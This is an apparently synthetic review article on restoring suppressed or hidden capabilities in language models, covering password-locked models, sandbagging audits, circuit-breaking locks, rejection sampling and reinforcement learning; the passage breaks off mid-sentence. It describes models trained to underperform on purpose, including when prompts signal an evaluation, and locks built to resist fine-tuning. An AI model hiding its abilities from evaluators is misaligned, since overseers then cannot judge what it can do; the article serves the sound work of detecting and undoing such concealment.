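# Outside Demonstrations and Self-Generated Demonstrations for Restoring Suppressed Behaviour in Language Models

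## What does it mean to restore a suppressed behaviour, and who can supply the examples?

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model on a narrow set of texts after its general training. It can change which abilities appear in the model's answers without removing the abilities. Developers sometimes want to restore an ability that has stopped appearing, either to measure what a model can do before they release it or to repair damage from earlier training. They usually do this by fine-tuning the model again on examples of the behaviour they want. People or a different model can write those examples, or the developers can collect them from the model's own output. The source of the examples affects how much work the restoration takes and what else it changes in the model.

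In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained a capable coding model, Deepseek-7B-Coder, to imitate the poor answers of a much smaller model, Pythia-1B, unless the prompt contained a password. With the password, it still wrote good programs. A developer who lacks the password sees only bad code. To get examples of good code, she could pay a programmer to solve a set of problems, or take solutions from another model, as Greenblatt and colleagues did with GPT-4. She could also have the model attempt each problem many times, run the programs against test cases and keep the few that pass.

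### Possessing and exhibiting a capability

Greenblatt and colleagues say that a system *exhibits* a capability if it produces high-quality responses across inputs that represent the task. It *possesses* the capability if it does so under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability. In their example, the task is translating single French words into English. A request to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt that includes a French–English dictionary is not, because the dictionary supplies the translations. The coding model clearly possesses its ability, because the default password, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", contains no information about C++.

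A suppressed behaviour is one that training has taught the model not to show by default, but that it can still produce under some reasonable prompt. When the behaviour is an ability, researchers often call it a latent capability. An absent behaviour is one that no reasonable prompt brings out. Greenblatt and colleagues admit that their definition makes absence hard to prove, since somebody may still find the right prompt.

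The easiest way to test whether a behaviour is suppressed rather than lost is to ask for it. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) compares GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 on 30 support conversations and finds that GPT-5 shows less restraint about giving advice. Adding a single instruction to reflect and validate, and not to advise unless asked, restored the restraint. A model that had lost the ability would not regain it so easily. The researchers do not claim that training suppressed the restraint, because they cannot see how OpenAI trained the model.

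Another test is how hard the capability is to relearn. By the standard in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a developer has completely removed a capability only if restoring it takes about as many resources as creating it in a model that never had it. Much fine-tuning falls well short of that standard. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models until they could barely generate stories with a feature labelled "Twist". When the researchers trained the feature back in, the models learned it from fewer samples than a control model needed and reached a lower final loss.

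These tests can give different results. A model may not show the behaviour under any prompt tried, yet relearn it within a few steps of fine-tuning. Strictly, such a model does not possess the behaviour, because the definition of possession counts only behaviour that prompting can elicit. But for a developer who is about to fine-tune anyway, fast relearning is probably the more useful evidence.

A suppressed behaviour can also be lost if training goes on long enough. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained small transformers on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the omitted rules, but their internal representations of those rules lasted for orders of magnitude more steps, during which the models could still interpret the rules when they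 occurred earlier in a text. The researchers then pretrained a transformer on English and French and fine-tuned it on English alone. It stopped writing French well before step 100, but its ability to encode coherent French began to fail only after about step 100. French returned at once if they put it back into the training data before that ability began to fail, but relearning was markedly worse if they waited until later.

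Luo and colleagues found that the time to suppression scales with 1/η and the time to loss of the representations with 1/η², where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Halving the learning rate would therefore double the first time and quadruple the second. We would expect this pattern if a steady push causes the suppression and accumulated random noise causes the loss. However, the separation appeared only in limited cases in larger open-source coding models. They also studied only supervised fine-tuning, so the result may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

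### How a behaviour comes to be suppressed

Suppression is often unintended. In *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities*, researchers fine-tuned several models on other models' answers to ordinary chat requests. Scores for instruction following and multiple-choice knowledge mostly held up, but some of the models became much worse at competition mathematics, even when the few maths problems were removed from the chat data. Brief training on chat answers that the same model had written before this fine-tuning usually restored its mathematical ability, which suggests that in those cases the ability had been suppressed rather than destroyed.

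A lower score does not by itself show whether a behaviour has been suppressed or lost. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning lowered general capability scores by 33.2 percentage points on average. On a benchmark where the answer to a maths problem must also obey a rule such as "lowercase letters only", correctness rose from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the model failed to follow the rule. A prompting test or a relearning test is needed to tell whether its rule-following was suppressed or lost.

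Reinforcement learning (RL) samples responses from the model, scores them and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A behaviour that earns no reward can become less likely as a result. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, use the term "support attrition" when training reduces a behaviour's probability from non-negligible to negligible. Developers also use RL to suppress behaviour deliberately. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning, unlearning methods and GRPO (an RL algorithm that scores several responses to one prompt against each other) as ways to stop a specific bad behaviour.

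In experiments, researchers lock a behaviour on purpose, as in the coding case, so that they know the model has the ability and how good it is. Most of the direct evidence on restoration comes from such models, which researchers locked using supervised fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that a password lock can be a simple conditional rule, whereas the reasons an ability stays hidden in an ordinary model may depend on context in much more complicated ways. There is even less evidence on restoring behaviour that RL has suppressed.

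### What training on examples does

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Researchers call the resulting distribution over answers the model's policy and write it π. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a prompt x and an example answer made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, and adjusts the model to reduce this loss:

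L = − Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The loss on an example answer is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each actual next token, with the sign reversed. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds about 0.7 to the loss, while a token at one in a hundred adds about 4.6, so training adjusts the model more for tokens it considered unlikely. The exponential of the average loss per token is the text's perplexity for that model. Low perplexity means that the model might have written the text itself.

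No term in the sum measures whether the answer is correct. SFT makes a wrong solution more probable just as readily as a right one, so any quality control has to happen beforehand, when the examples are chosen. The formula also doesn't directly include who wrote the answer. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, write the loss over all possible answers as −Σ π\*(y|x) log π(y|x), where π\* is the policy that supplies the examples. Comparing outside data with self-generated data therefore means comparing choices of π\*. If the developer replaces the programmer with GPT-4, or GPT-4 with the model's own best attempts, she changes only π\*.

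Imitation can teach a model any behaviour that somebody can demonstrate, but not one that people can only judge (*What Broke & Why*, 2026). Rejection sampling gets around this limitation by turning judgements into demonstrations. The developer samples many responses from a model, keeps those that pass a check and trains on them. Expert iteration is repeated rejection sampling, in which each newly trained model produces the next round's samples.

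The check changes how often each response appears in the training data, but it can't add responses that the model never writes. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x, let r(x,y) be 1 if that response passes the check and 0 if it fails, and let p(x) be the share of the model's responses to x that pass. The kept responses then follow the distribution π(y|x) · r(x,y) / p(x). If p(x) is zero, the developer has no responses to x to train on, and a person or another model has to provide the first good answer.

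### Whose model wrote the data, and when

Discussions of self-generated data often conflate two distinctions. Data are *on-policy* if the current model produced them, and *off-policy* otherwise. Zhao and colleagues count even a model's own older outputs as off-policy. Data are *on-model* if they come from the model in training or from an earlier or differently prompted version of it, and *off-model* if a person or a different model wrote them. On-model data therefore include all on-policy data and plenty of off-policy data.

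de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, adopted the second pair of terms because the first pair did not fit their results. They began with answers by GPT-4.1 that expressed a trait, such as concern for animal welfare, and had either GPT-4.1 or the small student model, Qwen3.5-4B, rewrite them. Neither set of rewrites was on-policy. Yet the student kept more of its accuracy on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, when it trained on its own rewrites. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* describes a stranger example. The researchers told models to talk like a pirate, recorded the answers, and then trained each model on its own pirate answers under an ordinary prompt. This caused little or no loss of ability, apart from a lower score on an instruction-following test that penalises the style directly.

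Authorship may be a proxy for how close the examples are to the student's own distribution. When de la Fuente and Conmy had the rewriting done by Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model from the same family judging by its name, the student's GPQA accuracy held up about as well as with its own rewrites. Rewrites by Sonnet-5, from outside that family, lowered the student's accuracy. The researchers conclude that closeness to the student's distribution matters more than the teacher's strength.

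How recently the model generated the examples also matters. Chen and colleagues sampled answers once from the initial model, kept the correct ones and trained on them, a method they call Self-SFT. For a similar gain on the target task, it harmed performance on other tasks more than RL did. Resampling the answers at the start of every epoch (one pass through the training data) substantially reduced the harm. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a reason to expect some benefit from fresh data: off-policy examples teach the student in situations that the teacher gets into, so after an early mistake that the teacher never makes, the student drifts further and further from anything it met in training.

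An experiment that compares another model's old answers with the student's fresh ones therefore varies both which model wrote the answers and when. The table separates these two factors for the sources a developer might use.

| Who writes the examples | On-model? | On-policy? | What the developer needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A person | No | No | Somebody who can do the task well |
| Another model | No | No | Access to a model that can do the task |
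| The same model before suppression | Yes | No | A saved copy, or its stored answers |
| The same model under a special prompt | Yes | No | A prompt that brings the behaviour out |
| The current model, filtered | Yes | Yes, until the first update | A reliable check, and some responses that pass |

The answers produced with the special prompt may well come from the current weights, but the developer samples them from π(y | special prompt, x) and then trains π(y | x), because she wants the behaviour to appear without the prompt. Under the ordinary prompt, the same answers might be very improbable. The first training update also changes π, so the remaining filtered samples in the batch come from an earlier version of the model. Developers who resample once per epoch accept some outdated samples to save computation.

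### Performance recovered, examples spent, damage elsewhere

Performance recovered is the share of the lost performance that training brings back. If A stands for accuracy on the task, the share is

(A after training − A suppressed) / (A ceiling − A suppressed)

A model that scores 10% while suppressed, 40% after training and 50% at its ceiling has recovered three quarters of the lost accuracy. For a locked model, the ceiling is its score with the password. When the suppression was accidental, the score before the harmful fine-tuning can be used as the ceiling, if it was measured. Without either score, researchers can report only the raw gain in accuracy, which may make a partial recovery look complete.

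For outside data, the number of examples used is the number of demonstrations. For self-generated data, it is fairer to count every response the developer generated and checked, because she may throw most of them away. Greenblatt and colleagues plot their results this way, against demonstrations for SFT and against solutions generated and evaluated for RL. The two counts are not directly comparable, because an expert's worked solution and a sampled program that fails its tests differ greatly in expense.

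Chen and colleagues measure damage to other abilities by the non-target tasks drop, which is the average fall in accuracy on a set of other tasks from before training to after. Their set included mathematics, as well as two safety benchmarks because fine-tuning often erodes safety training. A repair starts from the suppressed model, so the drop does not include damage done by the earlier training. An average can also hide a bad result on one task. Tests of only instruction following and multiple-choice knowledge would have shown little harm to the models that lost their ability in competition mathematics after training on another model's chat answers.

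## How few outside demonstrations bring back a hidden capability?

A single outside demonstration can restore a capability that supervised fine-tuning has hidden, if the task calls for a long written answer. Greenblatt and colleagues showed this in 2024 with password-locked models, and several groups have since built models to the same design. The original models had about seven billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, so it matters whether the result holds in larger ones.

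### Building the lock

Greenblatt and colleagues needed two sources of answers to the same problems: a strong policy, which solves the task about as well as they could manage, and a weak policy, which usually fails. They combined the answers into one training set:

D = {(x, W(x))} ∪ {(password + x + password, S(x))}

Here x is a problem, W(x) is the weak policy's answer and S(x) is the strong policy's. Training was ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the whole set for eight epochs, with fresh answers drawn from both policies before each epoch. In four fifths of the weak examples, the prompt contained a wrong password, such as "Fluffy rugs are the best.", presumably so that the model would react to one particular sentence rather than to anything out of place.

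A small model like Pythia-1B, used as the weak policy, often makes no meaningful attempt at a problem, so the researchers first trained it to imitate the strong policy. Its answers then look like real attempts, even though most are wrong. This matches the situation of a developer who can usually get at least a poor demonstration from somebody.

The researchers built locks for four realistic tasks. The coding task has 3,837 problems that GPT-4 can solve. MATH has 12,500 mathematics problems that require written reasoning. In the critique task, the model has to explain what is wrong with a faulty program, and its explanation counts as correct if its text-similarity score against a reference explanation is high enough. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, which the model answers with a single letter and no reasoning.

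| Task | Base of the locked model | Strong policy | Outside demonstrations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | Deepseek-7B-Coder | The same base, fine-tuned on GPT-4's answers | GPT-4's answers |
| MATH | Deepseek-7B-Math | The same base, with no further training | GPT-4's answers |
| Code critiques | Deepseek-7B-Coder | The same base, fine-tuned and then trained by reinforcement learning | Reference critiques by GPT-4 |
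| MMLU | Mistral-7B | The correct answers | The correct answers |

### One example, hundreds of passes

On the three tasks with long answers, one to four demonstrations recovered most of the performance that demonstrations could recover, and 512 were not much better than four. Scores on coding and MATH came close to those with the password. Critique scores improved just as quickly but levelled off well below the score with the password.

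These counts are numbers of distinct examples, which are a poor guide to the amount of training. With k demonstrations, for k below 256, Greenblatt and colleagues trained for 256/k, 512/k or 1,024/k epochs and reported the best average score on the test problems. A model trained on one demonstration therefore saw it at least 256 times, and a model trained on 64 saw each one between 4 and 16 times. Using test scores to choose the number of epochs slightly inflates the result, but a developer who can score answers to test problems could do the same without more demonstrations.

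Restoring the hidden capability on MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a whole written response contains more information than a multiple-choice answer and is harder to memorise. The correct letter out of four carries at most two bits, and a model can memorise a few dozen letters without changing how it answers other questions.

On MATH, putting up to ten worked examples of the same kind in the prompt did not bring out the ability. Paraphrases of the password and two simple jailbreaks also failed.

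The single-demonstration result has since held up in a model ten times larger. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest about sandbagging, which means hiding one's abilities during a test. A red team made two locked models, Cedar and Oak, from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and mixed them with harmless decoys. A blue team, which did not know which models were locked, fine-tuned models on a single transcript of Claude solving the task, again training for many epochs and keeping the best one. Cedar, which underperformed on many tasks, scored higher every time than it did with the password. The blue team ran out of time to test Oak on Intercode CTF, a set of hacking challenges and the only task where it underperformed. When the researchers ran that test after the game, Oak gained about 35 percentage points.

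The password improves Oak's score by only 13 points. The demonstration recovered nearly 270% of the performance the lock had removed, so it must have done more than undo the lock. Some of the decoys improved too, one of them by 10 points on a test of difficult science questions. In tic-tac-toe, most models reached close to 100% because the opponent always plays the same way and the model can repeat the moves from the transcript. A jump in score after one demonstration is therefore weak evidence that a capability was hidden.

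Why should so few examples be enough? Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, suggest that a password lock works like a switch. They locked eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice science questions. Fine-tuning recovered between 90% and 103% of the lost accuracy on average, depending on the model. They then unlocked the same models without any training, by editing the activations, which are the vectors of numbers that a model computes at each layer. At a few chosen layers they made this replacement:

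h → h − (h·v)v + t·v

Here h is the activation vector, and v is a direction of length one that separates the model's average states with and without the password. The edit replaces h's component along v with t, the average value of that component with the password. In one of the models, moving t gradually from its locked value to its unlocked value left accuracy flat until roughly 60% of the way, when it jumped. In the two models tested, two examples of each state were enough to find a direction that recovered 97% of the gap, and five of each recovered all of it.

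If fine-tuning pushes a model over the same threshold, one long demonstration could plausibly be enough. This is a guess, since changing weights differs from editing activations. Le and colleagues also took their examples from the unlocked state, which a developer without the password cannot do.

### Demonstrations from a weaker model

The good results depend on high-quality demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained their locked models on answers from Llama 7B, which is less accurate than the hidden policy. The trained models were more accurate than Llama 7B but often far less accurate than the same models given the password, and more demonstrations did not close the gap.

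The researchers suspect that a stronger model outperforms its teacher because it cannot fully imitate the teacher's mistakes. One variation of the experiment fits this explanation. They trained some models with two passwords, one for good answers and one for middling ones. When fine-tuned on middling demonstrations, these models matched the accuracy of the demonstrations faster and more closely than ordinary locked models did. A model that already has a way of producing middling answers may simply use it.

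Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues argue that their result weakens the conclusions of such a test. If the earlier model was much worse at the task, a low score may reflect that model's limits. Reinforcement learning after a few mediocre demonstrations can raise the score further, but it requires a way to check answers.

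### Unlocking one task by training on another

A developer may have demonstrations for only part of what she wants to restore. Greenblatt and colleagues studied this case by training a model on 512 demonstrations from a single domain and testing it on the others. On MATH, training on one branch of mathematics or one level of difficulty worked as well as training on a mixture. A model locked on both coding and MATH largely regained both after training on either. On MMLU, the results varied with the subject. When each domain had its own password, training on one domain still unlocked others, although these locks were of poorer quality to begin with. Transfer was also strong with far fewer demonstrations, such as four on MATH.

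Le and colleagues' activation edits help explain this. In models locked on two sets of questions, they found the direction v using one set and applied it to the other. It recovered 91% to 98% of the gap on average, about as much as a direction found on the target set itself. A direction found on school science questions also brought out knowledge about hazardous biology. The direction seems to represent that the model is withholding an answer, regardless of the subject.

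Transfer failed when the lock covered a single task. Taylor and colleagues found that one demonstration of almost any task improved Cedar's performance on all tasks. But Oak underperformed only on the hacking challenges, and demonstrations of other tasks barely improved its performance on them. One demonstration from a set of reasoning tasks raised Oak's score on those tasks by 7 points but did not raise its hacking score. The blue team also tried general training, teaching models to stop refusing harmful requests, but scores on most tasks fell.

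These findings are compatible with the earlier ones. Greenblatt and colleagues always trained on problems where the lock was active. The lock spread even to a domain they left out of the locking data. Oak's lock was inactive on the reasoning tasks, so there was no lock for training on them to remove. A developer who suspects that a model is hiding a specific ability therefore needs a demonstration of that ability, or of something the same lock covers. In a post about the password experiments, Roger and Greenblatt add that a model that hid its abilities deliberately might also influence how training on one task carries over to others. Password-locked models don't do this, so the good transfer results may overstate how well training would transfer in a model that did.

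### Does it help if the answers come from the same base model?

Greenblatt and colleagues repeated the experiment using answers from the strong policy instead of outside demonstrations. For the three long-answer tasks, the strong policy comes from the same base model as the locked model, and the locked model imitates it when given the password. The strong policy's answers are therefore close to what the locked model would write if it were unlocked. In practice, a developer could get such answers only from a saved copy or with the password.

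Changing the source of the demonstrations made no meaningful difference, except on code critiques, where the strong policy's answers did significantly better. Because of how Greenblatt and colleagues built each strong policy, this result supports a much narrower conclusion than the general claim that outside demonstrations are usually as good as the model's own.

For coding, the strong policy had trained on up to ten GPT-4 answers to each of the problems later used for the demonstrations. Both sources of demonstrations were therefore close to GPT-4's solutions, and the locked model had already learned to write like that when given the password. One would expect equal results in this case, so they are little evidence of how well demonstrations unfamiliar to the model would work.

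MMLU is not much more informative, because demonstrations from different sources can't differ much when each answer is one of four letters. The strong policy for MMLU was the list of correct answers, so for this comparison Greenblatt and colleagues trained another Mistral-7B on correct answers and had the locked model learn that model's probabilities for each option.

MATH offers the cleanest comparison between outside demonstrations and the model's own. Its strong policy was Deepseek-7B-Math with no further training, which is the same model before it was locked. GPT-4's solutions were fully outside demonstrations, and they restored the ability about as efficiently as the model's own solutions. But they may be quite ordinary text for a model trained on so much mathematics. Their perplexity under the locked model would show how unusual they were.

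The critique results are harder to interpret. The score measures closeness to the reference critique, so the reference critiques are perfect answers by definition, yet training on them left the model well short of its score with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues attribute the gap to how they made the strong policy. They fine-tuned it on reference critiques, then improved it with iterated DPO (direct preference optimisation), in which the model repeatedly writes pairs of answers and learns to favour the one that scores better. This took the policy beyond what imitating the references could achieve.

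The strong policy's critiques may have worked better because they were more familiar to the locked model and so easier to imitate. Or the strong policy may have learned a way of writing critiques that scores well whichever model imitates it. One could separate these explanations by training a different model with the same DPO procedure and using its critiques as demonstrations. If those critiques also closed the gap, familiarity would not be the reason.

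Critiques were the only task where reinforcement learning had shaped the hidden skill, and the only one where good outside demonstrations clearly fell short. This suggests that outside demonstrations may only partly restore an ability that a model acquired through reinforcement learning, though one task is weak evidence. Supervised fine-tuning suppressed the skill here, so the result is not evidence about behaviour that reinforcement learning has suppressed.

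### How easy were these locks to undo?

During locking, the models trained on many good answers with the password attached. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that this may have made the hidden ability unusually "salient". Without the password, a good answer is very improbable, but it may still be more probable than in a model where the same ability is hidden for natural reasons. They expect that a less salient ability could need many more demonstrations, and they consider their results less informative about accidental failures than about deliberate hiding.

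Roger and Greenblatt also suggest that a model that underperforms on purpose might never have trained on good answers to the task, and would have to work out what a good answer looks like. This could raise the number of demonstrations needed, although more capable models generally learn from fewer examples. On balance, they think 100 optimal demonstrations would probably close 95% of the gap on a task as narrow as MATH. By optimal they mean very good and close to how the model itself would best do the task, and they admit that such demonstrations may be very hard to create.

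One experiment suggests that a few demonstrations can restore a skill even if the model has not practised it in exactly the form the developer wants. Greenblatt and colleagues trained a model to solve problems well in English and badly in Spanish, with a different notation for the mathematics. The model had seen plenty of good solutions in English, but the locking data contained none in Spanish. Training on a few good Spanish solutions was still enough to make it solve problems correctly in that form.

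Another result suggests that the locks may have been fragile. Training on a few of the weak policy's answers, which the locked model already imitated, increased accuracy on two of the four tasks. The model had nothing to learn from these answers, so the training must have disturbed the lock itself. The effect was small, and it was strongest after four times as many epochs as Greenblatt and colleagues used for good demonstrations, so they believe it explains only a small part of their main result. Random disturbance also isn't generally enough to open a password lock. When Le and colleagues added noise to the weights of their eleven models, they recovered at most 3% of the gap.

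Greenblatt and colleagues also worried that fine-tuning makes only shallow changes to a model, which more fine-tuning can easily reverse. To test this, they used a toy task that small transformers, with 18 million parameters, could learn from scratch. The model receives four digits and must apply to them a sequence of functions chosen from a list of 32. The weak policy treats half of the functions as if they did nothing. Some models learned the strong policy first and were locked by later fine-tuning, while others trained on the locking data from the start.

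The models locked from the beginning needed two to four times as many demonstrations to reach the same accuracy. Among the others, those locked for longer were also harder to unlock. All of them eventually unlocked with a small number of demonstrations, so a deeper lock, at least in a toy model, increases the number needed but doesn't prevent unlocking. If the same factor applied to a task that needs four demonstrations, the developer would need 8 to 16.

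### Locks that resist fine-tuning

Hofstätter and colleagues, in *The Elicitation Game* (2025), compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which usually means adding a fixed vector to a model's activations. According to Le and colleagues, prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden capabilities, steering failed, and only fine-tuning worked on code generation. Hofstätter and colleagues therefore recommended fine-tuning. Prompting evidently opens some locks, although it did not open the MATH lock, and it takes little effort to try first. Le and colleagues dispute the finding about steering, because their own method of editing activations matched fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions.

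*The Elicitation Game* also introduced a lock that is harder to remove. Hofstätter and colleagues combined the password lock with circuit breaking, which trains the model so that its internal representations move away from their usual values when the password is missing. When Le and colleagues built models this way, fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the lost accuracy. But with the password, the models scored within four percentage points of the original, and removing the circuit-breaking component restored the ordinary lock. A developer would therefore have been wrong to conclude from the failed fine-tuning that the models lacked the capability.

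It is not clear how general this failure is, because the figure for fine-tuning comes only from models that Le and colleagues built themselves.

The scoring method can also affect how much recovery is measured. Le and colleagues tested an activation edit on a circuit-broken model released by Hofstätter and colleagues. The edit appeared to recover 89% of the gap when they scored only the letter the model chose. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the recovery fell to 35% once they counted only coherent answers. Fine-tuning experiments that score a single letter could overstate recovery in the same way.

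The available results on suppression by reinforcement learning come from editing activations, so they don't show how many demonstrations would restore the behaviour. Le and colleagues used GRPO to train a small model to answer wrongly whenever the prompt indicated an evaluation. Its accuracy on those prompts fell from 85% to 4%, and editing the activations recovered 99% of the gap. When the model was instead trained to underperform over a whole written answer, the edit failed in three of four training runs unless it also damaged the model's fluency. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) describes suppression by reinforcement learning in models with seven to eight billion parameters, which also kept their accuracy in the honest condition.

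A capability can therefore survive this kind of suppression. But Le and colleagues found that the direction separating the locked and unlocked states after reinforcement learning was nearly perpendicular to the one after supervised fine-tuning, so the number of demonstrations needed to restore the capability could differ from the numbers for password locks.

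## When can a model recover the behaviour from its own samples?

A developer who has no good demonstrations can still restore a suppressed behaviour if the model occasionally produces it and she can recognise it. Success depends mostly on how often the model produces the behaviour and how reliably she can recognise it.

### Sampling, filtering and repeating

In rejection sampling, the developer trains the model on its own answers that pass a check. Expert iteration repeats this with each newly trained model. If the first round makes good answers more common, the second batch of samples contains more of them.

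Greenblatt and colleagues used a slightly different filter on their password-locked models. In each of 50 rounds, they sampled one answer to each of 640 problems and fine-tuned on the 64 best answers, breaking ties at random. They also tried keeping 16 or 256, but 64 worked best for the same amount of computation. Because they chose the 64 from the whole batch, most presumably came from the easier problems. That may do little harm on MATH, where training on demonstrations from one difficulty level also unlocked performance at the others.

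The method comes from work on board games and on teaching models new skills. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, trained a neural network to play Hex, in which two players try to connect opposite edges of a board. The network imitated a slower "expert", a search program that simulates thousands of games before each move, and the improved network then guided the next round of search. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had a language model write out its reasoning, kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, trained the model on it and repeated the process. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, introduced the name "rejection sampling fine-tuning" for a single round. They sampled 100 solutions to each question in GSM8K, a set of grade-school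 word problems, and raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7%.

The language-model versions can only filter answers that the model has already written, whereas the search in the original Hex version can find moves that the network would hardly ever play.

### How rare can the behaviour be?

Let p be the probability that an answer shows the wanted behaviour. As an idealised illustration, suppose that p is the same for every problem, that answers are independent and that the check never makes a mistake. With Greenblatt and colleagues' settings, a batch then contains 640p good answers on average. All of them survive the selection unless there are more than 64, so their expected share of the training set is about

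min(1, 10p)

The true figure is slightly lower near p = 0.1, where some batches contain fewer than 64 good answers. Selection therefore makes a rare behaviour up to ten times as common in the training data as in the model's output.

| p | Good answers per round, on average | Chance of at least one in a round | Expected share of the 64 kept | Chance of at least one in 50 rounds, if p stays the same |
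| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 32 | almost 100% | 50% | almost 100% |
| 0.01 | 6.4 | 99.8% | 10% | almost 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.64 | 47% | 1% | almost 100% |
| 0.0001 | 0.064 | 6% | 0.1% | 96% |
| 0.00001 | 0.0064 | 0.6% | 0.01% | 27% |

If the model learned to reproduce exactly the mixture it trained on, p would grow tenfold each round and go from 0.001 to 1 in three rounds. Real training is slower, because one pass over 64 examples moves the model only part of the way towards that mixture. Luck also matters at the start, because at p = 0.001 slightly more than half of first rounds contain no good answer. The 64 training examples are then randomly chosen failures, which teach the model little because it already writes such answers. At p = 0.00001, nearly every round contains no good answer.

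A stricter filter would discard every failure, even if only one answer remained. Since a single outside demonstration, repeated hundreds of times, was enough to unlock models on tasks with long answers, a single good sample might be enough too. This is a guess, because those demonstrations came from stronger models. If it is right, the developer's main problem is finding the first good answer. If each sample has probability p of being good, she needs about 3/p samples for a 95% chance of finding one, which is 3,000 at p = 0.001, 300,000 at p = 0.00001, and three billion at one in a billion. Whether a success rate counts as "near zero" therefore depends on how many answers she can generate and check.

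A high p doesn't guarantee useful data either. Yuan and colleagues found that LLaMA-7B, after ordinary fine-tuning, solved a question in about 53 of 100 attempts, but those solutions used only about five distinct lines of calculation. The 33-billion-parameter version was right about 89 times, with fewer than three distinct lines. Training it on its own solutions did not improve it. Variety probably matters less for unlocking an ability than for improving one, at least when the answers are long.

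### Locked models trained with rewards alone

Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether a locked model could recover the suppressed behaviour without demonstrations. During training, they scored each answer 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was not.

Expert iteration used 32,000 scored answers over 50 rounds. The researchers compared it with iterated DPO, which ran for 12 rounds. In each DPO round, the model wrote two answers to each of 1,100 problems, and training used only the pairs with one right answer and one wrong answer. If each answer is right with probability p, a pair is usable with probability 2p(1 − p), so about 105 of the 1,100 pairs would be usable at p = 0.05 and about two at p = 0.001. The researchers also tried PPO, a more complex reinforcement learning algorithm, but struggled to get it to work.

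The baseline fine-tunes the locked model on filtered answers from the weak model, with the same filter and number of samples as in expert iteration. Because the weak model never improves, the supply of good answers doesn't improve either. Comparing the baseline with expert iteration can therefore show whether it matters that the locked model generates its own data as it gets better.

Expert iteration and iterated DPO recovered most of the hidden accuracy on code and critiques when the weak model that the locked model imitated was good enough. Both did worse on MATH when the weak model was Pythia-1B, which is so bad at mathematics that the locked model seldom produced a correct solution. When the researchers locked models to imitate a fixed random distribution over tokens, reinforcement learning had no good behaviour to reinforce. In a variant with graded scores, however, one such model scored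 above chance after its first round of DPO. The researchers found this very surprising and suspect that the lock was fragile, like those that weakened after training on bad answers.

On critiques, good outside demonstrations had not fully restored the hidden skill. The reward for this task used the same measure of quality that had shaped that skill, so training on the reward pushed the model towards it.

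The same kind of loop has achieved much less where the ability was weak rather than hidden. Zelikman and colleagues started with the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, which solved 3.1% of the GSM8K test problems when shown worked examples. After 36 rounds it solved 10.1%, and by the end only 25% of the training problems had contributed any reasoning to train on. The smaller GPT-2 did not begin to improve, even on arithmetic. The comparison with the locked models is loose because the models and tasks differ, but it suggests that rapid improvement from a few lucky successes is a sign that the model already had the ability.

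Greenblatt and colleagues warn that their experiments may have made the first successes too easy to find, because the locked models made real attempts at each problem and some of those attempts succeeded. A real model might never show the hidden behaviour during training, leaving nothing to reinforce. Taylor and colleagues add that models which underperform because of goals they have acquired or their reasoning about the situation may be harder to unlock than password-locked ones.

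### What reinforcement learning does to p

When GRPO compares a group of answers to one problem, each answer's weight in the update is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

where rᵢ is that answer's reward. If one answer in a group of eight is correct, its weight is about 2.6, while each wrong answer has a weight of about −0.4. Training therefore pushes hard towards a rare success. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, and the group has no effect. With p = 0.05, about a third of the groups contain a success, compared with fewer than one in a hundred at p = 0.001. The problem of finding a first good answer is the same as in expert iteration.

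Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check of the final answer provides the reward, can do more than make a model's existing answers more frequent. The main evidence comes from pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt has a 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ chance of counting as solved. If p = 0.01, that chance is 1% at k = 1 and 92% at k = 256. Large values of k therefore reveal abilities that are too rare to notice in ordinary use.

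Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models were better at k = 1. As k grew, the base models caught up and then overtook them. With Qwen2.5-7B, more training widened the contrast:

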